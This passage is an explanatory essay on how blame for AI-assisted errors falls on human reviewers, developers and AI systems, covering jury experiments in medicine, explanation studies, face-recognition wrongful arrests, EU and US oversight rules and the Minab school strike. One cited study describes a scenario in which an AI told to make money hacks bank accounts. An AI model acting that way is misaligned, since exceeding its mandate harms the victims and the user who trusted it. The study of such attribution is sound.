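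Elish thinks aviation rules encourage this. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of an aircraft, no matter how much of the flying the software does. Certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a crash then results from a bad handover, the autopilot has still met its standard, so only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

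A sign-off rule in an intelligence agency could shift blame from the system to the analyst. If the agency defines the system's job as producing leads for an analyst to review, a wrong lead is part of normal operation, and a false report means the analyst's review failed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes a medical case in which a chatbot recommends a drug that the patient should not take. People blame the nurse, whose job is now to check the chatbot's answers, instead of the chatbot.

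Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error made the machine show that it had delivered no dose when it had, so technicians repeated the treatment. The technicians could not have known about the error except from patients who felt pain, and the manufacturer got the blame. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when months of inquiry had identified the fault. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form mostly right after a highly publicised accident.

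By these criteria, the analyst is in a weaker position than the Therac-25 technicians. The analyst can't see why the system flagged the freight company, but can open the shipping papers. The signature also identifies someone to blame before anyone has examined the software.

Elish picked these accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. The Air France pilots made serious mistakes, and whether the blame was misplaced depends on how much of it they deserved. In some coverage the machine gets the blame instead, as in the headline that attributed the Minab school strike to AI alone.

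### Whether people blame the person or the machine

In experiments reported in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), people judged cases in which two teammates shared responsibility for something that went wrong. They assigned more responsibility to the human when the other teammate was an AI system, although the description gave them no reason to. This contradicts the intuition that people would readily blame the AI, especially when the public is already sceptical of it.

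*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found the reverse in a different situation. A user told an AI system to make money, and the system did so by hacking into bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. They also thought the AI had done more to cause the outcome and was better able to foresee it.

The difference may depend on what the person did. The user gave an innocent instruction and the system chose the crime, whereas the human teammate did the same work as the AI. An analyst who reviews a lead and signs a report about it does much more than give an innocent instruction, so the study of teams is probably the better guide.

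People may also blame a user for not knowing the system's limits. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants considered scenarios in which an AI system behaved badly. In every scenario, some of them blamed the person using it, most often for not understanding what the system could and couldn't do. Others blamed the programmer.

### Physicians who follow or reject an AI's advice

The studies closest to the analyst's decision come from medicine. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults and analysed answers from the 1,356 who passed their checks. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The physician either accepted the advice or rejected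 it and gave the other dose, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults in 2023. A higher rating means that people saw the physician as less at fault:

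| AI's advice | Physician's response | Dose given | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Larger dose | Accepted | Larger | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Larger dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Larger | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In the 2020 survey, agreeing with the AI protected physicians more than following normal practice did. Among physicians who gave the same dose, those who followed the AI's advice scored 1.22 points higher than those who went against it, whether the dose was the standard one or the larger one. Giving the standard dose raised scores by only 0.68 points.

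Agreement protected physicians much less in 2023, when it made a difference of 0.42 points. The order of the four ratings stayed the same, so Tacconelli and colleagues call their result a replication. The drop might mean people had become less deferential to AI, but the surveys also recruited participants and worded the question somewhat differently. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, said in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that perceptions of AI and their effect on human liability are "evolving quickly along with the technology".

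### Radiologists, mock jurors and error rates

Bernstein and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which the radiologist had missed something. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two malpractice cases, one about bleeding in the brain and one about an abnormality in the chest, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

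In the brain case, the radiologist missed a bleed in all three versions. When no AI was involved, 56.3 per cent of participants found against the radiologist. The figure was 50.0 per cent when an AI system had also missed the bleed, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and 72.9 per cent when the AI had detected it. In the chest case, 78.7 per cent found against the radiologist when the AI had disagreed with the radiologist, and about 65 per cent did in the other two versions.

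Some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong. Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that the AI was wrong 1 per cent of the time when it cleared a scan and 50 per cent of the time when it flagged one. Jurors who knew the 1 per cent figure were more forgiving of a radiologist who, like the AI, had missed the bleed, and only 34.0 per cent found against the radiologist. AuntMinnie reported in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* that jurors who knew that half of the AI's flags were false were also less harsh toward a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

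Bernstein suggested that people tend to assume "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and become more sympathetic when they learn otherwise. This explanation fits the second result better than the first. An AI that is wrong about only one in 100 of the scans it clears sounds very reliable, so jurors may have concluded that a bleed it missed was hard to see.

Blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a later experiment by Bernstein's group, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the flag, 74.7 per cent of participants found against the radiologist. This fell to 52.9 per cent when the radiologist read it once without the AI and again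 with it, missing the bleed both times. That was about the same share as when no AI was involved. Participants may have taken the second reading as a sign of care.

### How far the medical cases apply to analysts

The radiologists in these experiments wrongly rejected a correct flag, whereas the analyst wrongly approves a false one, so a high error rate can have the opposite effect on blame. If half of a system's flags are false, a radiologist has a good excuse for doubting one, but an analyst who signed a report on the freight company without opening the shipping papers is harder to excuse.

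The physicians who accepted the AI's advice are therefore a closer match. The ratings they received suggest that an analyst who follows a system that colleagues routinely use may seem more reasonable than one who overrides it, even if following it causes harm. But the physicians were using an approved system for its intended purpose. People might be less forgiving of an analyst who entered intelligence into a general-purpose chatbot, as may have happened with the false report about a Chinese ship.

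An intelligence agency would also rarely ask a jury to judge an analyst's decision. Supervisors, inspectors or a review board are more likely to judge it, and many of them know the work. Tacconelli and colleagues provide some evidence about how such people judge. They gave the same cases to 248 German physicians, who could serve as experts in German malpractice trials. Even with their professional knowledge, the physicians still gave a higher average rating to a colleague who accepted the AI's advice to use the standard dose (6.03) than to one who rejected it (5.31).

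A patient knows who provided the treatment and can sue, but the freight company may never learn that a system flagged it. Even if it does, it may be unable to find out who signed the report because the records are classified. An analyst may therefore escape outside blame for most errors but receive a great deal for one that newspapers report.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, observes that clinicians may face liability for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. It recommends that they record a reason for their choice other than the system's recommendation. An analyst could do the same, and could also note an initial view of the company's records before looking at the score, as in the experiment with two readings.

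None of these experiments varied whether the AI gave reasons for its advice, so they can't show what would have happened if the radiologist's screen had described the bleed, or if the physician had read why the system preferred the larger dose.

### Four ways an explanation could move blame

An explanation can make it harder for an analyst to claim ignorance. If the screen shows only a score of 0.91, the analyst can tell the board that nothing pointed to the shipments. If it lists "eleven shipments of machine parts, +0.41", the board can ask why the analyst didn't compare them with the shipping papers. The analyst then gets more of the blame, even if 9.6 minutes per lead was too little time to use the information.

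An explanation can also make the analyst seem more in control. An analyst who can read the reasons, choose how much detail to see and rerun the system without one shipment appears to be making a real decision. Hood's results are a good reason to let analysts adjust the detail, but doing so also gives a board another reason to treat the result as the analyst's own.

The explanation may instead make the system look like an agent with its own reasons. "I flagged this company because it supplies a front for the weapons programme" sounds like a colleague's judgment. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that an AI's advice influenced people's moral judgments about as much as social pressure from other people when it came with reasons, but comparatively little when it did not. Observers who recognise this influence might blame the system and excuse the analyst for being misled by its persuasive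 advice.

Finally, an explanation can expose a developer's mistake. If it lists the company owner's nationality as a reason for the flag, investigators can ask who let the model use nationality. Without an explanation, they might have to examine thousands of flags to notice the pattern. The explanation moves blame away from the analyst if it accurately reflects why the model flagged the company and is kept on record.

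These effects can work against one another. A list of reasons might make the analyst look careless and the developer look incompetent, leaving each with about the same share of the blame as before.

### The argument that explanations can hide the developer

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations may make it harder to trace responsibility back to people, although supporters of explainable AI often expect it to help. Their argument is about whom people see as responsible, and they don't think software actually is responsible.

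The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that we blame people in response to the reasons they acted on. An explanation appears to supply a system's reasons, so people can respond to those reasons as they would to a person's. Psychological research also shows that people blame agents more if they seem to have acted intentionally or to have been capable of preventing the harm. A system that explains itself may appear to have both qualities, which draws attention away from the people who designed it.

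Lima and colleagues next consider the people about whom the system decides. Suppose a bank's software tells an applicant that more collateral would have secured the loan. Explanations like this are supposed to help people contest decisions or get a better result next time. They also suggest that the applicant had some control over the outcome, and therefore some responsibility for it. But someone with no more collateral to offer gains no real control. And if the explanation misstates how the software reached its decision, following its advice may not change the result.

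Developers could exploit both effects because they choose what an explanation contains. A company facing criticism could emphasise that "the algorithm decided" or that the applicant had known what to change. Lima and colleagues want developers to be answerable, partly because developers usually have the most money to compensate victims and may keep selling unsafe systems if they escape responsibility. They recommend models that people can read directly, rather than post-hoc explanations, because a readable model keeps attention on its designers' choices.

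Lima and colleagues only briefly discuss a system's users, the group that includes the analyst. Users have power over the people affected by a decision but depend on the designers, and they may absorb the designers' responsibility because they are closest to the harm. This is similar to Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone.

The claim about blaming those subject to a decision is probably weaker in intelligence work, because the people affected seldom see the explanation. But officials and journalists might see it. If they read that the freight company shares an address with a sanctioned manufacturer, some may think the company brought the trouble on itself, even though the address had little effect on the score.

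In 2022 the argument relied mostly on research into how people judge one another and on evidence that people sometimes blame machines. One early study, however, had already found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. So Lima and two of the co-authors tested the idea.

### What the experiments on explanations found

Camilo Lima (2023) combined the argument with three experiments in a master's thesis at KAIST, a South Korean university. The experiments, with 1,153 participants in total, also appear in the paper *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023).

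In the first, 209 people read that a technology company had used an AI system to hire software developers, and that the system had rejected an applicant named Taylor. One group got no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked the necessary experience, and the last read that the system had rejected Taylor for being a woman. Participants rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the AI system, its developer and the company deserved.

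The ordinary explanation had no detectable effect on blame for any party. The discriminatory explanation substantially increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the company. Differences among the three groups accounted for about 17 per cent of the variation in blame for the developer and 8 per cent for the company. Blame for the AI system did not change significantly.

The second experiment was set in a hospital, where an AI system judged that Taylor, who had symptoms of a heart attack, was not a critical case. Taylor either received medication after an eight-hour wait or died. The third added kidney failure as a condition and race as a possible reason for the decision. Across all three experiments, an explanation alone had no clear effect on blame for anyone. A discriminatory explanation raised blame most for the developer, less for the organisation using the system, and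 hardly at all for the machine. A death raised blame most for the hospital.

Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. Developers decide which reasons a system can use, and users decide where to rely on it and so how much harm it can do. If that is right, people would focus on the intelligence system's developers when its reasons look improper, and on the agency when the company's assets are frozen.

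The results count against part of the 2022 argument. Explanations did not make people blame the machine more, and people who blamed the machine did not excuse the developer. Participants who emphasised the AI's role in the decision blamed the developer slightly more than others did. Blame for the machine depended most on whether someone thought a machine could be blamed at all.

But the experiments don't rule out the other effects. The explanations were a single sentence long, and participants had no way to tell whether they were true. Most importantly, the "user" was a company or a hospital that let the system decide, so nobody read the explanation, considered the case and signed off. An explanation that prevents an analyst from pleading ignorance might change blame considerably, but that effect could not have shown up in these studies.

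### Where the machine's share of the blame goes

People who blame a machine may eventually have to choose a person or an organisation instead, because a review board can't demote software. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm. The participants first divided 100 per cent of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. After learning that the AI could not legally bear fault, they divided it again among the other three.

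Thirty-six per cent of participants assigned some fault to the AI in at least one of their two cases. They did so more often when the deploying company had also contributed to the harm. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three people gave identical first answers but then reassigned the AI's 15 per cent quite differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer from all three | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
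| One participant's second answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | |
| Another's second answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | |
| The third's second answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | |

One participant moved the AI's whole share of the blame to the company that deployed it. A second increased everyone's share in proportion. The third reduced the company's share and gave more to the victim and the user.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the deployer doesn't absorb the AI's share. If a is the fault first assigned to the AI and ΔD is the change in the deployer's fault, the leakage is

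a − ΔD

For the three participants, this gives 0, 8 and 25 percentage points. Some leakage to the victim or the user occurred in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 per cent). That measure assumes the deployer should absorb everything, which is open to dispute. Under the more lenient standard that everyone's share should grow in proportion, leakage occurred in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent).

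Everyone received the same notice about the AI, and no comparison group answered twice without it. Some of the leakage may therefore reflect people changing their minds or being inconsistent. Still, the experiment points to a risk for the analyst. An explanation that makes the system look like an agent might seem to protect the analyst while people discuss what went wrong, but that protection could disappear once the board has to name someone who can bear the consequences.

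### The same wrong lead in four cases

Suppose the customs service has now corrected the clerk's mistake, but the agency's system still uses a three-month-old copy of the records. The old entries attribute eleven shipments to the freight company and are the main reason for its score of 0.91. The shipping papers name the right firm. The cases below differ only in the explanation on the screen. In each one, the analyst signs and the government freezes the company's assets.

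No study has tested these four cases together, so the last column is a prediction from the evidence above:

| Explanation | Who could have caught the error | Whom people would probably blame |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the name and score | The analyst, by searching the whole file; the staff who maintain the copy of the customs records | The analyst and the agency, though some would blame the system |
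| Visibly weak: the company uses the same port as a known supplier | The analyst, on reading it | Mostly the analyst, and then the developer |
| Plausible but unfaithful: the company shares an address with a sanctioned manufacturer | The developer, by testing the explanation; the analyst, by checking records it doesn't mention | The analyst or the agency at first; the developer if someone tests the explanation |
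| Accurate but based on old data: the eleven shipments | The staff who maintain the copy; the analyst, by opening the current record or the shipping papers | The analyst, and the records staff if the board traces the entries |

When a lead comes with no explanation, the analyst is the person closest to the error and has signed off on the lead, so Elish's account and the study of human–AI teams both predict that people will blame the analyst. The physician experiments predict some leniency, because the analyst followed a system in routine use. A low error rate might increase that leniency, because relying on a lead looks more reasonable if 95 per cent of past leads were right than if half were wrong.

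An analyst can catch the error most easily when the explanation is visibly weak. Hundreds of innocent companies use the same port, and the analyst needs no technical knowledge to see that sharing it proves almost nothing. The analyst can't plead ignorance, because the poor reason was on the screen. Lima and colleagues' experiments suggest that people would place more of the blame on the developer, but they tested discriminatory reasons and had no individual reviewer. Their results would apply more directly if the explanation had cited the owner's nationality. Even then, the board would probably ask why the analyst had approved the lead after reading it.

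The developer is most likely to escape notice when the explanation is unfaithful. The address is genuine, so an analyst who checks the company register will find that it matches, and the board will see a record of a reasonable check. The board may excuse the analyst, blame the company for its address, or conclude that the error was bad luck. To test the explanation, someone has to remove the address and run the system again. If the score falls only from 0.91 to 0.88, the address was not the main reason for the flag. The developer could have run that test before selling the system, but the analyst may have had no way to run it. Nobody has measured how people assign blame after learning that an explanation was unfaithful, though Lima and colleagues' findings about control suggest that they would blame the developer.

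When the explanation is accurate, the board can use it to find the out-of-date customs entries. This largely clears the model, which responded as designed to the data it received, and makes it easier to identify the staff who failed to update the copy. The experiments don't show how much people would blame these staff, because Lima and colleagues asked only about the AI, its developer and its user, and Nguyen, Xu and colleagues offered no separate option for whoever supplied the data. After Minab, former officers and others familiar with the campaign did blame the people who gather intelligence and compile target lists, so observers can blame people other than the last person to approve a decision.

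In this last case, how much the analyst is to blame depends on whether the screen shows the age of the customs data. If it lists the eleven shipments without a date, the analyst has little reason to suspect that the copy is old. If it also shows that the data are three months old, the analyst is more likely to catch the error, and missing it is harder to excuse.

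## What laws and agency rules require of the person who signs

A board reviewing the report on the freight company can ask what the rules required of the analyst before signing, instead of relying on its own sense of who was careless. Under some US police policies, officers may treat a computer match only as a lead. European Union law requires a person to review each match. US defence and intelligence policies hold staff responsible for how they use AI, and the law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify their targets.

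### Face recognition and the arrest of Robert Williams

Police who use face recognition receive leads much as the analyst does. They start with a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera. Software turns the face into a list of numbers, compares it with the numbers for millions of mugshots or driving licence photos, and returns the closest faces in order. An examiner picks one that seems to match and sends the person's name to a detective. As with any ranking, somebody comes first even if the culprit's photo isn't in the database.

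In October 2018, a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The city's police sent a frame from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose search led an examiner to an old licence photo of Robert Williams. According to a 2020 New York Times article, the examiner's report carried a warning in capital letters that the match was "an investigative lead only" and not probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest.

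A detective then put the licence photo in a line-up of six pictures and showed the line-up to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen only the video of the theft, picked Williams. The police used this identification to get a warrant. In January 2020 they arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The county prosecutor later dismissed the case, according to the Detroit television station WXYZ.

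On paper, the detective had heeded the warning, because a line-up is a further investigative step. But a line-up is weak evidence when software has chosen the suspect for looking like the culprit. Suppose one match in ten is right, and a witness picks the culprit 90 per cent of the time when his photo is among the six. If an innocent suspect looked no more like the culprit than the other five men, the witness would pick him about one time in six, and an identification would raise the chance that the police have the right man from 10 to about 38 per cent. If the witness picks an innocent lookalike 60 per cent of the time, an identification raises the chance only to about 14 per cent.

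Williams's line-up was even weaker because the contractor compared his photo with the same video that the software had used, so the second identification repeated the first. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that Phil Mayor, a lawyer for Williams, called the use of matched photos in line-ups a particular problem.

Williams sued Detroit, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) represented him. White (2024) reports in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that the city agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. According to the ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024), the aim is to end warrants that rest on an unsubstantiated face-recognition lead.

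The new rules address the step that failed by barring Detroit police from arresting anyone based on a face recognition match alone, or on a match followed directly by a photo line-up. Police must also have independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold a line-up. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* adds that the city must train officers on the technology's risks, including its higher error rate for people of colour, and audit every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to get an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce these requirements for four years, until mid-2028.

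The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) requires examiners and investigators to fill in their parts of a lead report and a vetting report for any face-recognition search. This paperwork supports the rules as a form of process accountability, but it can become mere form-filling.

The settlement specifies what counts as support for a match and what doesn't, whereas the warning on Williams's report stated only what the match was not. An equivalent rule for intelligence would forbid an analyst to report the freight company as a supplier based only on the flag and a customs record that the system had already read. Mayor told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, that officers can take the lead and then "do old-fashioned police work" to see whether there is any reason to suspect the person.

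The settlement binds only the Detroit police department. Williams's arrest was the first of at least three publicly known wrongful arrests in Detroit that followed a face-recognition match. In January 2025 The Washington Post counted at least eight such arrests in the United States. It also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a software match without any independent evidence against them, in most cases contrary to the department's own policy.

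At least two more cases have come to light since. In New York, police arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a match and a photo line-up, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim described. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in North Dakota, until her bank records helped show that she had been at home. That makes at least ten known cases. The true number is probably higher, because people seldom learn that police found them through software, and some may plead guilty before anyone finds out.

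### A person must review each match

EU law goes further than a warning in one area, the screening of airline passengers. Airlines must send booking records to police units in each member state, where software compares them with police databases and with "pre-determined" criteria for spotting terrorists and serious criminals. The law forbids any decision that harms a passenger if it is based only on the software's match. A person in the unit must review each match first.

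In June 2022, in *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19), the EU Court of Justice upheld the legislation behind the scheme but interpreted it narrowly, partly because of the error rate. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers found that at least five of every six people the software matched had been matched wrongly.

That is probably a far better record than SKYNET's would have been, but it still leaves reviewers with many false matches to catch. If 100 of 600 matches are right, a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the false ones and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones will pass on 100 false matches and 95 true ones. So even a fairly good reviewer would be wrong about more than half of the people they pass on for further action.

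The court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear, objective criteria, so that two reviewers would treat the same passenger alike. Units must document their reviews so that someone can check them later. A unit may pass a match on only if the review finds grounds for reasonable suspicion beyond the match itself. If the person and the software disagree, the authorities should give preference to the person's conclusion.

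Under this rule, an intelligence analyst could sign the report on the freight company only if the grounds for suspicion were sufficient without the score. The rule would not have helped if the clerk's mistake also appeared in the shipping papers.

In its second objection, the court held that criteria are not "pre-determined" if a machine-learning system can change them or their weights without human intervention and review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program produced a match. Passengers could then lose their right to an effective remedy, because they could not properly contest the result, for example by arguing that it was discriminatory.

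These two arguments rule out different systems. An agency can answer the first by freezing a model after training and having people approve each new version. A frozen neural network is still opaque, so the second argument would still apply. A post-hoc explanation might not satisfy the court either, because a passenger who refutes an unfaithful explanation has not contested the actual reason for the match. A short decision tree would answer both arguments.

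Critics of the ruling could answer that an opaque system with fewer false matches would put fewer innocent passengers under suspicion, which is a serious point when five matches in six are wrong. But the court was protecting the individual who wants to challenge a particular match, and the software's overall accuracy does little to help that person.

### The EU AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 extends human oversight to a long list of "high-risk" systems, including many that police use. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

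- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- interrupt or stop it

The Act requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It is one of the few laws to name automation bias, but it requires only that overseers can remain aware of it. It sets no minimum time for a review, so an agency could train an analyst on automation bias and then allow 9.6 minutes for each lead. The analyst would have little basis in the text for objecting, except the requirement for "support".

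The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate, and those services are the most likely to use the technology.

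A second check adds little if it uses the same pictures, as with the repeated reviews of the Minab target. In Detroit, the examiner and the contractor both compared one frame of video with one licence photo, and both chose the wrong man. The Act requires the two people to check separately, which keeps the second from deferring to the first but doesn't provide new evidence. Detroit's rule requires independent evidence, so it would probably have been more useful in Williams's case.

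Those duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as policing. The Act's ban on certain practices has applied since February 2025.

The date is irrelevant for most of these analysts because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. If an intelligence service and a police force buy the same face-recognition software, only the police will need two people to confirm a match, unless the law waives that requirement. The Act's entries on policing also mostly concern risks to people, so they might not cover a flag on a company, even one raised by a police force.

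The United Kingdom has a similar gap. Privacy International found that even when the British government regulates AI, it still exempts the intelligence agencies from many of the rules that bind other public bodies.

### US policies that hold staff responsible

American intelligence and defence agencies have written their own rules. Three documents address the responsibility of the people who use AI:

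| Document | What it asks of people | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| ODNI's AI ethics framework for the intelligence agencies (2020) | Consider where a human should exercise judgment, and who is accountable at each stage of a system's life | Guidance, which states that it is not a checklist |
| The Defense Department's AI principles (2020) | Use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible | Department policy, in general terms |
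| The White House's framework for AI in national security (2024) | Avoid certain uses, and provide human oversight and clear accountability for "high-impact" ones | In doubt since a review that began in 2025 |

The Defense Department's wording is the best known. Its personnel will exercise care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". Under this principle, they can't excuse an error by saying that the machine decided. But the principle doesn't specify how responsibility is divided among the developer, the manager who deployed the system and the analyst who used it, who are all personnel. After a false report, each could accept the principle and argue that it applies mainly to the other two.

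Another of the department's principles, traceability, applies more directly to an unexplained lead. It requires that relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation be open to audit. If the department gives an analyst a score and no information about the system, it has arguably fallen short of this principle before the analyst signs. The analyst could fairly cite that failure to a review board.

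Under ODNI's framework, staff should ask what a system is for, how much human involvement its risks call for, how they have tested it, and whether they can explain its output well enough for the purpose. If they ask these questions early, a manager could discover that nobody knows the false-positive rate. But the questions are not rules that an analyst can break, and a board would find it hard to hold anyone to them.

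The 2024 framework is the most specific, and one of its prohibitions applies directly to machine-generated leads. Agencies may not produce and circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless it carries enough warning for readers to recognise this. The rule protects the reader of the report, who is usually the person who decides what to do. If the report had said only that a system flagged the freight company, the sanctions official would have asked more questions.

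The word "solely" leaves a wide gap in the rule. The analyst behind the false report on a Chinese ship reportedly used a chatbot on genuine intelligence about the ship's manifest. Because the report had another source, it is debatable whether the rule covered it. Similarly, an analyst could add a customs record to the flag on the freight company and leave out the warning, even though the system had already used that record. A better test would be whether the conclusion would hold without the AI's output.

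For high-impact uses, such as classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that affects the person's liberty, the framework also requires agencies to test systems, train their operators and guard against overreliance. It calls for clear human accountability and a way to refer hard cases to more senior officials.

None of these texts is a statute, so the executive branch can change them without Congress, and which ones still apply in December 2026 depends partly on politics. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main order on AI and told officials to review the actions taken under it. The national security framework grew out of that order. The review did not automatically repeal the framework, but an analyst would need to ask the agency's lawyers whether the agency still applies it.

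The Pentagon's priorities changed in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that stresses speed and directs officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts with AI suppliers. These terms stop suppliers from imposing their own limits, so the law and the department's internal rules matter more. The strategy did not set out a replacement for the 2020 principle that personnel remain responsible.

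ODNI's later directive on AI requires that staff be able to challenge and reject AI-derived recommendations. Because it is a directive, it gives analysts stronger support than the 2020 framework does. Directive 203 is more dependable still in practice because it applies to the analysis whatever tools the analyst used, so a change in AI policy doesn't remove the duty to describe sources and explain the reasoning behind a judgment.

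### Good faith and the duty to verify a target

The law of armed conflict imposes the strictest duty to check, and the strike on the school in Minab has become the main test of that duty. The school was struck because a record still described the building as part of a naval base. Lawyers disagree about whether sincerely believing such a record excuses those who relied on it.

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, written in the weeks after the strike, separates three questions that public debate often merges: whether the strike broke the law of armed conflict, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible. A strike can break the law of armed conflict without being a war crime, much as a driver can be liable for an accident without going to prison.

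Two legal principles matter most for the first issue. Distinction requires attackers to target only military objectives. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective. Both appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the protocol, but these rules are widely regarded as binding on all states by custom.

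Just Security's analysis of distinction starts from an objective standard, under which the strike was unlawful on its face because the building was a school, whatever anyone believed. The United States adds the qualification that an attack is lawful if those responsible reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) gives good faith more weight and expresses doubt that the strike violated distinction, assuming the planners honestly took the building for part of the compound.

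The two analyses agree on precaution, where sincerity matters less. Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available. An officer under fire may have seconds, but the planners of the Minab strike were targeting a fixed building that US satellites could photograph, and unclassified images showed that it had become a school. Just Security finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with doing "everything feasible", and Opinio Juris concludes that the attack "almost certainly" violated the principle of precaution.

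Good faith therefore protects people who checked and were still deceived, but it offers little protection to someone who believed a record because they never looked at its date. The same distinction came up in the moral case of the analyst who skips the shipping papers, but here the law gives an answer. An analyst who helped plan the attack had to make any check that was feasible.

The duty falls on "those who plan or decide upon" an attack, and it is less certain whether that includes an analyst. Just Security notes that under US doctrine the Defense Intelligence Agency supplies target data, but Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander share the job of verifying it. They may not just accept a label inherited from a database. An analyst who signs a general report on a building and never hears about a strike is further from the decision, though everyone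 may rely on the report.

A legal review based on the same old data would have missed the error. Just Security describes this as a sign of systemic failure. It also warns that a tool like Maven may have passed on the old classification with "a false aura of analytical confidence", although officials said AI was unlikely to have caused the mistake. An article on the German-based Völkerrechtsblog casts doubt on whether anyone can neatly separate "human error" from the systems that shape how people see the intelligence.

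### Was the Minab strike a war crime?

For a war crime, the state of mind of those responsible matters much more. A negligent planner should have realised that the building might be a school but didn't. A reckless planner realised that it might be and went ahead anyway. In an intentional attack on civilians, the planner meant to hit them.

Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, which generally requires intent and knowledge. Even gross negligence does not meet that standard, and a mistake caused by an old database entry "falls well short". Commanders can be responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they knew of them or consciously disregarded clear information. Nobody has shown that a commander received a warning about the school.

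In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission instead found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission considered the school building "the intended point of impact". It thus rejected the possibility that a missile aimed at the neighbouring compound had gone astray. The US government had not answered the mission's requests for information.

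The planners intended to hit that building, but that doesn't mean they intended to hit a school. The mission relied on recklessness rather than intent. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes its finding that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted wilfully, "with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission had some precedent, since the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had also treated recklessness as enough for wilful attacks on civilians.

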